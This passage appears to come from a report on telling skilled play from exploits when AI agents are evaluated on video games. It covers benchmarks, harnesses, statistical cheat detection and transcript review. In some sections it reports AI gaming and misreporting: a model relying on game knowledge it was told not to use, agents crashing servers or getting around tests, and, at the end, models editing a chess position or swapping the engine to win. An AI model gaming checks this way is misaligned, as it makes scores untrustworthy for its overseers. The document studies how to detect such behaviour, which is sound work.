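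Fast reactions and rapid button presses are separate advantages, so evaluators need to limit them separately. A reaction delay makes the agent act on an old picture. In *Breakout*, this would badly hurt a program that follows the ball, but hardly affect one that predicts the landing point while the ball is still far away. A delay therefore makes the score depend more on prediction. A cap on button presses restricts how much the agent can do at once, but only if the evaluator applies it over short periods. A cap of five presses a second, averaged over a minute, allows 300 presses, so a program could save them up and press a button 60 times in the one second that decides a fight.

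Fine control matters a lot in some games, even without time pressure. Jiang and colleagues compared programs with four models that played from screenshots. In racing games, the programs averaged 100% progress and the best model averaged 18.2%. In rhythm games, the figures were 80% and 33.1%. The game was paused while the models chose their actions, so slow thinking can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that the programs could change keys on any frame, while the models chose one action at a time.

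Agents also differ in how well they use the controls they have. In the platform game *Give Up*, the player has to hold a direction key for the right length of time. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, made 12.3% progress before training on recorded gameplay and 92.5% after. The harness and its instructions stayed the same, but the share of key presses for which the model set a hold time rose from 1% to 47%.

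As with superhuman precision, human-like limits are fair if the score is meant to compare an agent's decisions with a person's, and unnecessary if it is meant to show how well a program can control something. The limits should come from measurements of people playing the same game and cover everything that gives the agent an edge. An agent isn't playing under human conditions if it has a human reaction time but still reads exact coordinates from RAM. Adding a quarter-second delay also makes little difference for a language model that already takes ten seconds to act.

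The comparison can also be unfair to the agent if its controls are clumsier than a gamepad. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues had a person play using the interface they had built for the models and only the information the models received. The person completed the first levels of a few games, so the interface was good enough to complete at least those levels.

### SpeedrunBench's three settings

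SpeedrunBench, from Patronus AI, shows most clearly how the interface changes the test, because Fujinuma and colleagues ran many of the same models on the same games through different interfaces.

In the *online* setting, where agents play live, Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, or about 44 minutes of game time, to win the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*. The human record is about 11 minutes. Grok 4.6 needed 477,140 frames, nearly 12 times the record. Kimi K3 got stuck around the point where the player receives the Pokédex, an early item. Scoring only whether the agent won the badge would have given Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 the same score.

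In the two *offline* settings, the agent edits a list of inputs between replays, starting either from a supplied run (*offline-seed*) or from nothing (*offline-scratch*). When a list fails, the agent learns how far the run got. Fujinuma and colleagues state in an earlier version of the paper that the agent gets no screenshots in these settings.

If a character keeps running right and the run always ends at the same distance, something there is probably killing it. The agent can add a jump shortly before that point, check whether the character gets further, and then work on the next obstacle. This takes persistence, careful record-keeping and some idea of how platform games work, but the agent doesn't need to see the game or react quickly.

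These are the results, in frames, for the first level of *SuperTux*. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the agent could test up to 200 lists per turn instead of one.

| Model | No supplied run | Supplied run | Supplied run, up to 200 tests per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,951 | 9,094 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
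| GLM 5.3 | 2,087 | 8,412 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | did not finish | 8,887 | 2,228 |

With one test per turn, no model got far from the supplied run's 9,498 frames. All four models that were given extra tests finished four to five times faster with them. The best and worst models in any column differ by less than 30%, so the number of retries mattered far more than the choice of model. One of these gains came from avoiding deaths. A chart in the earlier version marks 13 deaths in the supplied run and two in the improved one.

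The numbers aren't very stable, though. In the earlier version, GLM 5.2 finished the level without a supplied run, in 2,405 frames, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did not. In the October version, Gemini 3.7 Flash finished without one and GLM 5.2 did not. Whether a model can find its own route may depend on the attempt or on details of the set-up, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

GLM 5.2 cut its time on the first level of *Super Mario Land* from 5,643 frames to 2,314, within 3% of the human record, by testing about 220,000 lists of inputs over 114 hours. The level takes less than 40 seconds to play. The result shows that the model can improve its time through a long search, but not how well it would do on its first attempt or even its hundredth. Saved states would have reduced the computation the search needed.

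Human records are also an odd comparison for the offline settings. Fujinuma and colleagues compare all their results with records that people set live, by hand, but an offline agent effectively makes a tool-assisted run. One of their smaller experiments offers a better comparison. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol an 18,834-frame tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.* from 2003, and after 200 turns it had saved three frames. Hobbyists had long since beaten that run, but saving even three frames in a nearly perfect list of inputs is hard.

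In *Mario Kart 64*, the record depends on a shortcut that skips most of the track. No model used it, so the gap between the models and the record reflects knowledge of the shortcut as well as driving skill. In the maze game *Astray*, Fujinuma and colleagues varied how much the agents could find out in advance. In one condition, the agents could open the game and its documentation, load the maze and simulate it themselves, so the task became reading code and searching for a path. In the other, they could open neither the game nor its documentation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's best unaided route took 2,338 frames, much slower than the supplied route's 1,697.

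### Memory and tools

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses suggest that what a harness saves for the model can matter as much as what it shows the model. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with a second harness. Even with effort set to "none", the score with the second harness was 34 points higher than the best score with the standard one.

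In November 2026, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, again scored higher with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models (100%) than with the standard one (70.3%), according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Neither score alone shows an exploit. The adapted set-up gives the model no extra information about the puzzles, but lets it keep its own earlier thoughts, as human players do without help. Calling the 100% an exploit would require other evidence, such as evidence that the model had access to the environments' code. The 70.3% is the right score for comparing models from different companies, because they all use the same harness. The 100% shows what this model can do with memory features its maker designed for it. It can't be used to tell whether a later model is better, because no model can score higher.

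ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the human testers had no such tools.

Navigation tools have caused the most confusion in *Pokémon*. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in 406 hours, GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps, and Claude used 35,000 actions on a small part of one. Karten and colleagues object that nobody can compare these results, because the games, the units and the harnesses (the software around each model) all differed. A success could be due to the model, the harness, or assumptions an engineer built in to make the screen easier to read.

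When Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue*, its harness marked the walkable squares on the screen and kept a map of explored areas, using data from RAM. Zhang and colleagues report that the harness's maker also changed it during the run and sometimes gave direct instructions, such as to stay on a particular floor. In VideoGameBench, with none of this help, the same model didn't reach the first checkpoint of *Pokémon Crystal*. This shows that finishing *Pokémon Blue* with the tools was poor evidence that Gemini could navigate without them, though it doesn't measure how much the tools helped, because the games and time limits differed.

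Karten and colleagues address this by describing every harness under the same five headings: what the model is told about the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets, and any special training. They also tested five models with one shared harness, which included a route finder and separate helper agents for battles and puzzles. In *Pokémon Emerald*, the fastest model took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average to beat the first gym leader. An average human took 1 hour 22 minutes, and an expert speedrunner took 18 minutes. In their competition, no model made real progress in this task without an elaborate harness.

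### Has the model read the walkthrough?

Later models seem to need much less help. According to qingze, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* "with a minimal, vision-only harness", without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game. Anthropic published no code, step count or number of attempts, so qingze built a harness that fit the description and tried to reproduce the result.

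In this harness, Fable 5 got a screenshot and its own notes each turn, and could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, it replaced the conversation so far with a summary. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This supports Anthropic's claim as far as the first badge, but it is one run covering only a small part of the game.

qingze's claim that the game was live is less clear. According to the model's instructions, the game advances only when the model acts. The session lasted 6 hours and 45 minutes, but the in-game clock advanced only about 19 minutes, which would be hard to explain if the game had kept running while the model thought. Whether the game pauses between actions would decide the result in *Super Mario Land*, though it hardly matters in a turn-based game.

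Reading the model's reasoning, qingze found that Fable 5 had written in its notes on turn 78 that it would have to collect an item called Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next town. The parcel didn't come up in the game until 141 turns later. The model also knew in advance which Pokémon its rival would choose. It must have learned these things in training, since *FireRed* is very thoroughly documented. It evidently relied on this knowledge even though it had been instructed, in capital letters, not to.

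The harness showed the model little during the run, but it had no control over what the model already knew. Using that knowledge is not dishonest, and a person who had played the game before would do the same. It does mean that the result does not show that the model can explore an unknown world by sight.

To test how much this knowledge helped, qingze's *The Brave Wanderer* gave Fable 5 the same harness and another 2,000 turns on *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game. Its Chinese translation had come out only that January, so the training data probably contained few guides to it.

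| After 2,000 turns | *FireRed* | *Team Rocket Edition* |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the story completed | about 10% | about 1% |
| Time a human would need to get as far | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Times the model wrote that it was blocked | 264 | 905 |

The tenfold gap in the first row exaggerates the difference, because the fan-made game is much longer. Measured in human playing time, the model got about a third as far. It still learned the menus, won battles and worked out rules about the map, but it was bad at finding its way. It walked past a Pokémon Center and couldn't find it again hours later, when a quest required going there.

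Missing knowledge is a plausible explanation, but qingze acknowledges that the fan-made game also begins in a confusing warehouse, which might have slowed the model down even if it had read a guide. One run of each game isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

Fujinuma and colleagues tried a similar comparison with ten models in the offline-seed setting. They paired *Pokémon Blue* with *Tuxemon*, a far less famous open-source game of the same kind. On *Pokémon*, every model found a faster run than the one supplied, but by no more than 1%. On *Tuxemon*, four of the ten never produced a list that reached the first gym, but GLM 5.3 and Grok 4.6 improved the supplied run by 6.9% and 5.9%.

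The models' rankings on the two games were only weakly related, with a correlation of −0.18. Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one. They may be right, but ten models are too few to show it, because the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. The *Pokémon* ranking is also based on differences of less than 1%.

The result has also changed between versions of the paper. In Fujinuma and colleagues' earlier version, Kimi K3 shortened the *Pokémon* run by 24.4%, mostly by avoiding the lost battle at the gym, while the best improvement on *Tuxemon* was 5.9%. This made *Pokémon*, the famous game, look easier to improve, whereas it looks harder in the later version. The supplied runs may matter more than what the models knew. The *Pokémon* run came from Claude Opus 5's live play and the *Tuxemon* run from a script,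 so they probably contained different amounts of waste.

A cleaner test would change only the map. qingze plans to do this with *FireRed*, rearranging the towns and roads but keeping the graphics and rules. A model that navigates by sight should do about as well as before, while one that follows a remembered route will go the wrong way.

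## How can an evaluator tell from a run which kind of solution it was?

Rearranging the map of *FireRed* would separate two kinds of play because only one depends on the old map. Evaluators can test other games the same way, by changing one thing an agent might rely on at a time and seeing whether the score falls. A stored list of inputs works only if the game unfolds as it did before, predicting random numbers requires the generator's hidden state, and playing from the screen requires seeing it. Before changing anything, evaluators can also check whether the agent was luckier than would be likely in a fair game.

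### How lucky can a fair player be?

Suppose an agent is about to act. Let H be everything it has observed so far, A its action, and F all the random events still to come. Its policy is non-anticipating if, for every possible action a,

P(A = a | H, F) = P(A = a | H)

where the bar means "given". In words, once we know what the agent has seen, learning the future random events doesn't help us guess what it will do.

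Taken literally, this condition can pass an agent that predicts the game's random events when they come from a PRNG. Past coin flips can reveal the generator's state, and then H already determines F. Learning F adds no information, so the equation holds even for an agent that calculates every flip. The evaluator therefore has to compare the real game with the game as announced, in which every random event is drawn independently with the stated odds. An agent passes if its actions fit the events that actually come next no better, on average, than they fit a fresh set of events drawn with the same odds.

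Such an agent can't expect to guess more than 50 out of 100 fair coin flips correctly. Each flip has an even chance of landing heads regardless of the earlier flips, so each guess has an even chance of being right, whatever method the agent uses.

The argument extends to games with real decisions if we work backward from the last one. There, a non-anticipating agent can't choose its action based on random outcomes still to come, so on average it can do no better than the action with the highest average score. That average becomes the value of reaching the last decision, and we use it to apply the same reasoning to the decision before, and so on back to the start. This gives the best expected score under fair randomness. An agent with foresight can exceed it, as the falling-block player did by averaging 550 points when the fair maximum was 400.

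A fair player can beat the average in a single run, so the evaluator needs to know by how much. Each guess has a variance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so 100 guesses have a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of √25 = 5. An agent with 97 correct guesses is (97 − 50) / 5 = 9.4 standard deviations above the mean. The exact chance of getting 97 or more is about 1 in 7.6 × 10^24. This chance is the same for every fair strategy, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how the agent chose its guesses.

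Occasional prediction is much harder to spot. An agent that can predict one flip in ten and guesses the rest will average 55 correct out of 100, which is one standard deviation above the average for pure guessing. Over 10,000 flips it will average 5,500 correct, which is ten standard deviations above, because the standard deviation is only 50.

Most games aren't this simple. In *NetHack*, for example, nobody knows the best expected score, so a very high score might just reflect very good play. But an evaluator can instead count lucky events whose odds are known and don't depend on skill.

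### Forty-two pearls in *Minecraft*

The best-known count of this kind comes from a dispute between human speedrunners of *Minecraft*. To finish the game, a player needs up to 12 magic eyes, each made from a pearl and some powder. The fastest way to get pearls is to trade gold with creatures called piglins, and 4.73% of trades (20 in 423) produce them. The powder comes from rods, which creatures called blazes drop half the time when killed.

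The Minecraft Speedrunning Team's *Dream Investigation Results* (2020) examined six consecutive livestreams by a player called Dream. He got pearls in 42 of 262 trades, when about 12 would be normal, and rods from 211 of 305 blazes, when about 152 would be. The exact probabilities are similar, at 1 in 177 billion for the pearls and 1 in 114 billion for the rods, although the pearls look much more extreme in standard deviations (8.6 above average, compared with 6.7 for the rods). An evaluator should calculate the exact probability, because counts of rare events exceed their average by a wide margin more often than they would under a bell curve.

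These figures are still unfair to Dream, because people examined his streams after noticing that he was lucky. With enough players and enough streams, somebody will have a very lucky streak. The team corrected for this by assuming that a dishonest investigator had picked the most damaging data available.

| Correction, each added to the ones above | Pearls | Rods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 177 billion | 1 in 114 billion |
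| The count could have stopped at the most suspicious moment | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 21 billion |
| Any unbroken series among Dream's 11 streams could have been the lucky one | 1 in 1.2 billion | – |
| Any of 1,000 runners could have been the lucky one | 1 in 1.2 million | – |

The third row allows for 66 possible series of streams (11 × 12 / 2). The corrections weaken the evidence from the pearls by a factor of more than 100,000. The rods are much better evidence because only the first correction applies to them. The investigators looked at the rods because the pearls were suspicious, not because the rods themselves looked lucky.

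The team then combined the two probabilities with a standard formula and multiplied the result by 90, because an investigator could pick two of ten kinds of random event, in order, in 10 × 9 ways. The final figure was 1 in 7.5 trillion, which the team calls an upper bound on the chance that any *Minecraft* runner would ever be this lucky.

Dream hired an anonymous astrophysicist, who at first put the chance at 1 in 10 million. One argument was about whether the point at which runners stop trading inflates the count of successes. Runners stop once they have enough pearls, so a series of trades tends to end on a success. Only the final stop affects the combined count, though, because each run picks up where the last one left off. In Photoexcitation's *Agreements with and Counterarguments to "Response of Critique of Dream Investigation Results"* (2021), the astrophysicist accepts this but still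 prefers a different formula that makes the luck 10 to 100 times less surprising. The two sides also used different counts of the streams that could have produced a suspicious streak.

The moderators rejected most of the criticism. According to Dot Esports, they thought only one objection "arguably holds any water", namely that ten kinds of random event might be too few. Counting 37 kinds, as Photoexcitation suggests, would change the result by a factor of about 15.

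Photoexcitation's revised estimate was 1 in 100 million, about 75,000 times higher than the moderators', but Photoexcitation also concluded that there is "very strong evidence that Dream cheated". Both figures are the chance of such luck in an unmodified game, not the chance that Dream was innocent. Even so, a modified game was a far more believable explanation than such an unlikely streak. Vice's *Huge Minecraft Streamer Dream Embroiled in Bizarre Speedrunning Scandal* reports that Dream admitted in 2021 to having used a modification that raised the drop rates in the six streams. Kotaku quotes him as saying that the moderators were "mostly right".

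The counts couldn't show how Dream got the pearls, because altered odds, prediction and luck manipulation can all produce 42 pearls in 262 trades. To rule out the last two, the team read the game's code. The generator that decides the trades gets a new seed only when the player loads a world, and in this part of the game the program draws 6,000 to 9,000 numbers from it every twentieth of a second. No human could time a trade to get the right number. For each blaze, the game creates a new generator with a seed that depends partly on a clock counting in nanoseconds.

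An AI agent that controls an emulator frame by frame might be able to time a trade that precisely. If an agent had produced Dream's numbers, the evaluator would know that chance didn't explain them, but would still have to find out whether the agent had changed the game or predicted its random numbers.

### Two billion dungeons

When a game has few enough possible starting states, investigators can check every one instead of arguing about odds. *Diablo*, a 1997 game about fighting through a dungeon, generates its 16 levels from the date and time, to the second, when the player starts a new game. The layouts don't change after that. There are 2,177,452,800 valid starting times, from 1970 to the end of 2038.

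In 2009, Maciej "Groobo" Maselewski published a Diablo run of 3 minutes and 12 seconds in a category that lets players replay a section until it goes well and then join the best sections together. In each of the first nine levels, the stairs down were a few steps from the entrance. *Analysis of Groobo's Diablo WR Speedrun*, by Cecil and Brown, reports that a team of players and programmers worked out how the game generates its levels. The team searched every possible seed, including those for impossible dates, and found none that produced that series of stairs.

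The team then looked for the games that the levels had come from. It matched 13 levels exactly and another partly, and these belonged to at least 13 different games, all started between 22 and 24 December 2008. The matching was possible because the state of *Diablo*'s generator, like that of the toy one, can be worked out from its output. Each level's seed is the generator's state without its plus or minus sign, so one seed leaves two possible states. A second level's seed shows whether both levels can belong to the same game and, if so, when that game started.

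The final fight provided separate evidence. The team recreated it from the same seed with what appeared to be an identical character, so the monsters should have made the same moves as in the video. They did for a second and a half, then diverged. The recreated fight matched the video only after the team raised the damage of the player's fireballs from 38–91 points to 78–129, the damage a level-26 character would do, although Groobo's character appeared to be at level 12.

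Groobo replied that the run had always been "segmented/spliced" and that he had never presented it as anything else. Speed Demos Archive, which had published the run, removed all his *Diablo* runs in September 2024 but offered to reconsider if he could provide something concrete. PC Gamer's *Diablo speedrun sleuths proved its 15-year world record was fake* points out that his reply doesn't explain the impossible series of layouts. Cecil and Brown consider the run illegitimate but accept that he may have meant no harm.

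The time itself was possible. The team later made a tool-assisted run that finished a single valid game in 1 minute and 46 seconds by the archive's timing method, so the 3:12 alone would not have shown that anything was wrong.

An AI evaluator can do a similar check with much less work by recording the seed and every input, then replaying them in a clean copy of the game. If the replay ends with a different score, either the recording is incomplete or something changed the game during the run, such as the agent writing to RAM. But a replay can't detect whether a player knew the random numbers in advance. The *NetHack* players who started in a carefully chosen second and SWAGGINZZZ would all pass, because their games were valid.

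### Replacing the random numbers halfway through

Both investigations had to work from old recordings. In a blog post about the *Minecraft* case, also called *Dream Investigation Results* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests that new data could help, for instance another speedrun under controlled conditions. With an AI agent this is easy to arrange, and the agent can even play the second half of the same game many times with different luck. The procedure is as follows:

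1. Before the run, the evaluator decides when to save, for example every ten minutes.
2. At each of these times, they save both the game and the agent, including its notes and conversation.
3. They let the agent continue with the generator untouched. Repeating this shows how much the score varies because of the agent's own choices.
4. They return to the save, give the generator a new hidden state chosen at random, leave everything else as it was, and let the agent continue. They do this many times, with a new state each time.
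5. They compare the scores from the untouched and reseeded continuations.

For a non-anticipating player, the original future is one random future among many. If the evaluator runs one untouched continuation and 99 reseeded ones, such a player has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest on the untouched one, ignoring ties. At one save, this may happen because the original future was a favorable one. If it happens at save after save, in several games, the agent is almost certainly using information about the original future.

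In the coin game, the evaluator could save the game after 50 of the 100 flips. The table shows the expected number of correct guesses in the remaining 50, assuming that the predictor notices the new state at once and guesses at random for the five flips it needs to identify it.

| Player | Untouched, last 50 flips | Reseeded, first 5 flips | Reseeded, all 50 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesser | 25 | 2.5 | 25 |
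| Stored list | 50 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Predictor | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |

The stored list never recovers, because it was made for another game. The predictor recovers so quickly that its total hardly changes, so an evaluator who compared only totals could easily conclude that it wasn't exploiting the game. The evaluator should look at the first few random events after each reseeding, where even a good predictor has to guess. One reseeding gives only five useful flips, but 20 give 100. The predictor will get between 50 and 65 of those right, depending on how well it uses the early flips, compared with all 100 in the untouched game. The evaluator can also reseed so often that the predictor never has time to recover.

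A real generator takes longer to identify than the toy one, so the drop should last longer and be easier to see. The evaluator can also use the length of the drop to help infer the agent's method. An agent that reads the generator's state from RAM can recover before the next random event and may show no drop at all, so the evaluator has to detect it by cutting off its access to RAM.

Reseeding can also make an honest player look like an exploiter if it changes something the player has already seen. *Diablo*, for example, stores a level's seed instead of its layout, and rebuilds the layout from the seed each time the player returns. If an evaluator replaced those seeds, an honest player would come back to a different level and lose time. The new random state should affect only events that the game hasn't yet decided or shown.

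### Why the best run is the wrong one to test

Testing only the run with the highest score can make a fair player look as if it exploited the random numbers. Suppose 1,000 agents each guess 100 coin flips by following a fixed pattern that has nothing to do with the coin. The best of them will probably get about 66 right, with around 33 of those in the second half. If the evaluator replays that agent's game from the halfway point with the same random numbers, the agent makes the same guesses against the same flips and gets the same 33 right. With new random numbers, it averages 25. The difference of eight looks like foresight, but it comes entirely from picking the luckiest agent.

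A spectacular run is a good reason to test an agent, but the test should use new games, which nobody has chosen for being lucky. The *Minecraft* rods were convincing for much the same reason. Evaluators should also decide in advance how many games to run, since stopping as soon as the result looks suspicious is another way of selecting for luck.

### Covering the screen and moving the ball

Reseeding only tests whether an agent relies on particular random numbers. An agent can also ignore the screen or rely on the wrong thing in it. The evaluator can test whether an agent needs the picture by blacking it out for a second while the game continues. An agent that reacts to the screen should do worse, while one that replays a stored list of actions or reads the game's RAM will be unaffected. Showing the agent an old picture works in much the same way. If the agent's score doesn't fall in these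 tests, the evaluator needs to find out why.

The blackout has to come when the program needs the picture. A *Breakout* program that has already predicted where the ball will land may still return it during a short blackout, even if the program normally uses the screen. The evaluator should try blackouts of different lengths, including some that start just after the ball has bounced in a new direction.

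An evaluator can distinguish an agent replaying a stored list of actions from one reading the game's RAM by moving an object during play. If the evaluator shifts the paddle ten pixels to the left, an agent that responds to the paddle's position will move it back, whether it reads that position from the screen or from RAM. An agent replaying a stored list will make the same moves as before, leaving the paddle out of place, and miss the ball.

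In *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rebuilt three Atari games so that researchers could pause them, edit almost anything and resume. They used these versions to test the popular claim that neural networks playing *Breakout* deliberately dig tunnels through the bricks. The networks often clear a column of bricks, which lets the ball through to bounce around above the wall and score quickly.

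Tosch and colleagues gave a trained network a wall in which one column had only one brick left, and repeated this for every brick in the wall. A player who wanted a tunnel would aim for that last brick. The network cleared one central column very quickly and a few nearby bricks fairly quickly, but most of the others took about equally long. It seemed to send the ball to its usual places whatever the wall looked like, which is good evidence that it wasn't planning the tunnels it made. In another test, the network coped with many launch angles that it had probably never seen. But when the ball moved straight up and down, the network sometimes kept returning it from the exact centre of the paddle and made no progress.

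Tosch and colleagues' work on *Amidar*, a maze game with enemies, shows how such a test can go wrong. They wanted to move enemies towards the player and see whether the agent ran away. But the enemies in the original game seem to follow a fixed table of positions, so an enemy that the evaluator moves will jump back to the next position in the table. An agent that ignored the moved enemy might look careless when it was right to expect the enemy elsewhere. The researchers had to give the enemies new movement rules before the test made sense.

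### An agent that watched its opponent

In *Pong*, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and a strong player presumably watches the ball. In the Atari version, the computer opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding that trained agents judged the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The agents played worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved.

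One of the changed versions makes the opponent stand still after it returns the ball. This makes the game no harder for a person, but it removes the most important clue for an agent that judges the ball's height from the opponent's position. Standard maps of which pixels influenced the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agent was attending to everything that mattered, but the maps couldn't show what it was using each object for.

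Watching the opponent's paddle is an effective way to beat this particular opponent in *Pong*, and the paddle is on the screen, so the strategy is not an exploit in every test of the game. But most readers would take a high score to mean that the agent can follow a ball, and the score is poor evidence of that.

Delfosse and colleagues then looked for the same problem in other games. They wrote more than 200 small changes to Atari games, most of which make the game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. In one version of *Freeway*, where a chicken must cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. To check how hard the changed games were for people, they had participants practise an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for another 15, and then play a changed version for 15.

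People improved on 13 of the 15 games, did slightly worse on *Bank Heist* and clearly worse on *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze had changed. The neural networks did worse on most of the games. IMPALA, the most robust type, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15, and the other types lost more. All the networks had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, which stopped them from memorising a list of moves but not from relying on the wrong clues.

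Some agents received a list of objects instead of a picture and made their decisions with readable rules. Their performance fell less, by under 30% on 9 of the 15 games. New colours hardly affected them, but many changes to a game's rules still hurt their performance.

A fall in score shows that an agent depended on something that changed, but finding out what takes more work. A network that fails when the enemies turn blue may have a sound strategy but not recognise them. The fall in *Pong* is more informative, because the only thing that changed was the one researchers already suspected. Testing people also helps, since a change that confuses them may just have made the game harder. The *Ms. Pac-Man* result is hard to interpret for that reason. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the players may have been tired or have learned safe routes that no longer worked in the new maze.

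The title's comparison with human intelligence is broader than the experiments support, because they covered only networks trained on one Atari game at a time. Programs written by language models can do much better, as shown by the *Flappy Bird* programs that survived stronger gravity and narrower gaps. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that their changes to the games will become less useful if people start training agents on the changed versions.

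### Reading the program

If the agent is a program written by a language model, the evaluator can also read its code, which none of the tests so far require. A stored list of actions is usually easy to recognise, because the actions depend on a frame number and not on anything the program observes. So is a table of special cases for particular seeds.

A program that predicts the game's random numbers may contain a constant from the game's random number generator. *Minecraft*, for example, uses Java's built-in generator, which multiplies its state by 25,214,903,917 at every step, as the Minecraft Speedrunning Team explains. A program that plays from the screen has no obvious reason to contain that number. An evaluator who finds it can remove that part of the program and run the game again to see whether the score depended on it.

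Other shortcuts are much harder to see. A rule such as "wait two frames before opening the door" looks like ordinary timing, even if the agent chose it because it produces a lucky result. If the agent is a neural network, the evaluator has no written rules to read, only millions of numbers.

### Reading the transcript

The evaluator can also read the transcript to see how the agent arrived at its solution. AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* describes a transcript as a log of the task instructions, the model's comments and reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. In a game, the transcript may show that the agent opened the ROM, downloaded someone else's inputs or tried thousands of random seeds, which might not be visible in the finished run.

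Transcripts are often too long for people to read in full, so CAISI had language models search its old ones for cheating (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Three models read each transcript along with a list of known tricks, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, the official score and the intended solution. Each model reported what it found, where, and how confident it was from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case if the average confidence was at least 5, and people then checked the cases of successful cheating.

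Successful cheating was rare, apart from the 4.8% on the benchmark where agents crashed servers. Hamin and Edelman report that agents found a solution by searching online in 0.3% of the logs from one set of hacking challenges. On a programming benchmark, agents looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of the logs and got around the tests in 0.2%. These are minimum figures, since the reviewers may have missed cases.

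At such low rates, even an accurate reviewer can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain successful cheating. A reviewer that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones will report 27 real cases and about 199 false ones. Only about one flag in eight will be right, so an evaluator who disqualified every flagged run would mostly disqualify honest ones.

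CAISI found several ways to reduce these errors. It started with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can discard a false alarm but won't see a case that nobody flagged. Telling the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, since they no longer had to guess whether an unusual method was allowed. Clearer rules for the agents also reduced false alarms. When reviewers disagreed, the cause was often an unclear rule, which CAISI then rewrote. CAISI also recommends publishing transcripts where possible, so that outsiders can spot problems more easily. For example, after a loophole was found in one programming benchmark, community members used the published logs to assess how it had affected the leaderboard. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later joint paper on building and checking tools for reviewing transcripts, to which CAISI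 contributed along with the UK's AI Security Institute and other evaluators.

A transcript may show an attempt to cheat that failed. On the hacking challenges, all 14 models that CAISI examined tried at least once to guess the secret answer without solving the task, and none succeeded. An agent in a game might likewise try to read RAM, get an error message and then play honestly for the rest of the run. An evaluator can learn something about the agent's behavior from the attempt, but the score is still evidence of skill.

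Mistaking an exploit for skilled play is harder to avoid than the reverse. A model that learned a list of inputs during training can replay them without opening a file or searching for anything. It can also work out a random number without writing down the calculation. A transcript that shows no exploit is therefore weak evidence of fair play unless the agent also passes tests that don't depend on what it wrote.

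### What each test can miss

The tests can give different results for the same run. A stored list may pass a check of its lucky events if it needed little luck, but fail as soon as the paddle moves. A predictor that watches the screen will fail the check of lucky events but still work when the paddle moves.

| Test | What it detects | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting lucky events | Foresight, luck manipulation or altered odds | Runs chosen because they were lucky; wrong odds | Occasional prediction in a short run |
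| Replaying the inputs in a clean copy | Edited memory, altered rules, joined recordings | Incomplete recordings; a different version of the game | Prediction, stored lists, well-chosen seeds |
| Reseeding during play | Prediction and stored lists that rely on known random events | Changes to things the player has already seen; runs chosen for luck | Predictors that recover quickly; agents that read the new state from RAM |
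| Blacking out or delaying the screen | Stored lists and hidden access to RAM | Players that planned ahead and didn't need the picture at that moment | Predictors that also watch the screen |
| Moving objects | Play that doesn't react | Impossible positions; games that undo the change | RAM readers and predictors that react normally |
| Altering the game slightly | Reliance on the wrong clue or on one exact version | Unfamiliar colours; changes that make the game harder | Shortcuts that the change leaves intact |
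| Reading the code | Stored lists, special cases for seeds, copies of the PRNG | Harmless code that looks suspicious | Lucky timing that looks ordinary; neural networks |
| Reading the transcript | Forbidden files, downloaded solutions, searches for seeds | Failed attempts; permitted methods that look unusual | Remembered solutions and unwritten reasoning |

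## Which design choices make the distinction enforceable?

Tests like these catch an exploit after an agent has used it. An evaluator can also build the game so that the exploit fails or earns nothing. That takes far more effort than writing "do not cheat" in the instructions, so it helps to know how well such an instruction works.

### Why a written ban is not enough

Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, asked language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human. The models entered their moves by typing commands on a computer that also held the chess engine and the record of the position. OpenAI's o3 tried to win by means other than ordinary play in 88% of its runs, and o1-preview in 36% of 123 runs. The models changed the recorded position, swapped the opponent for a weaker one, or had another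 copy of the engine choose their moves. o3 won some games this way but none by ordinary play.

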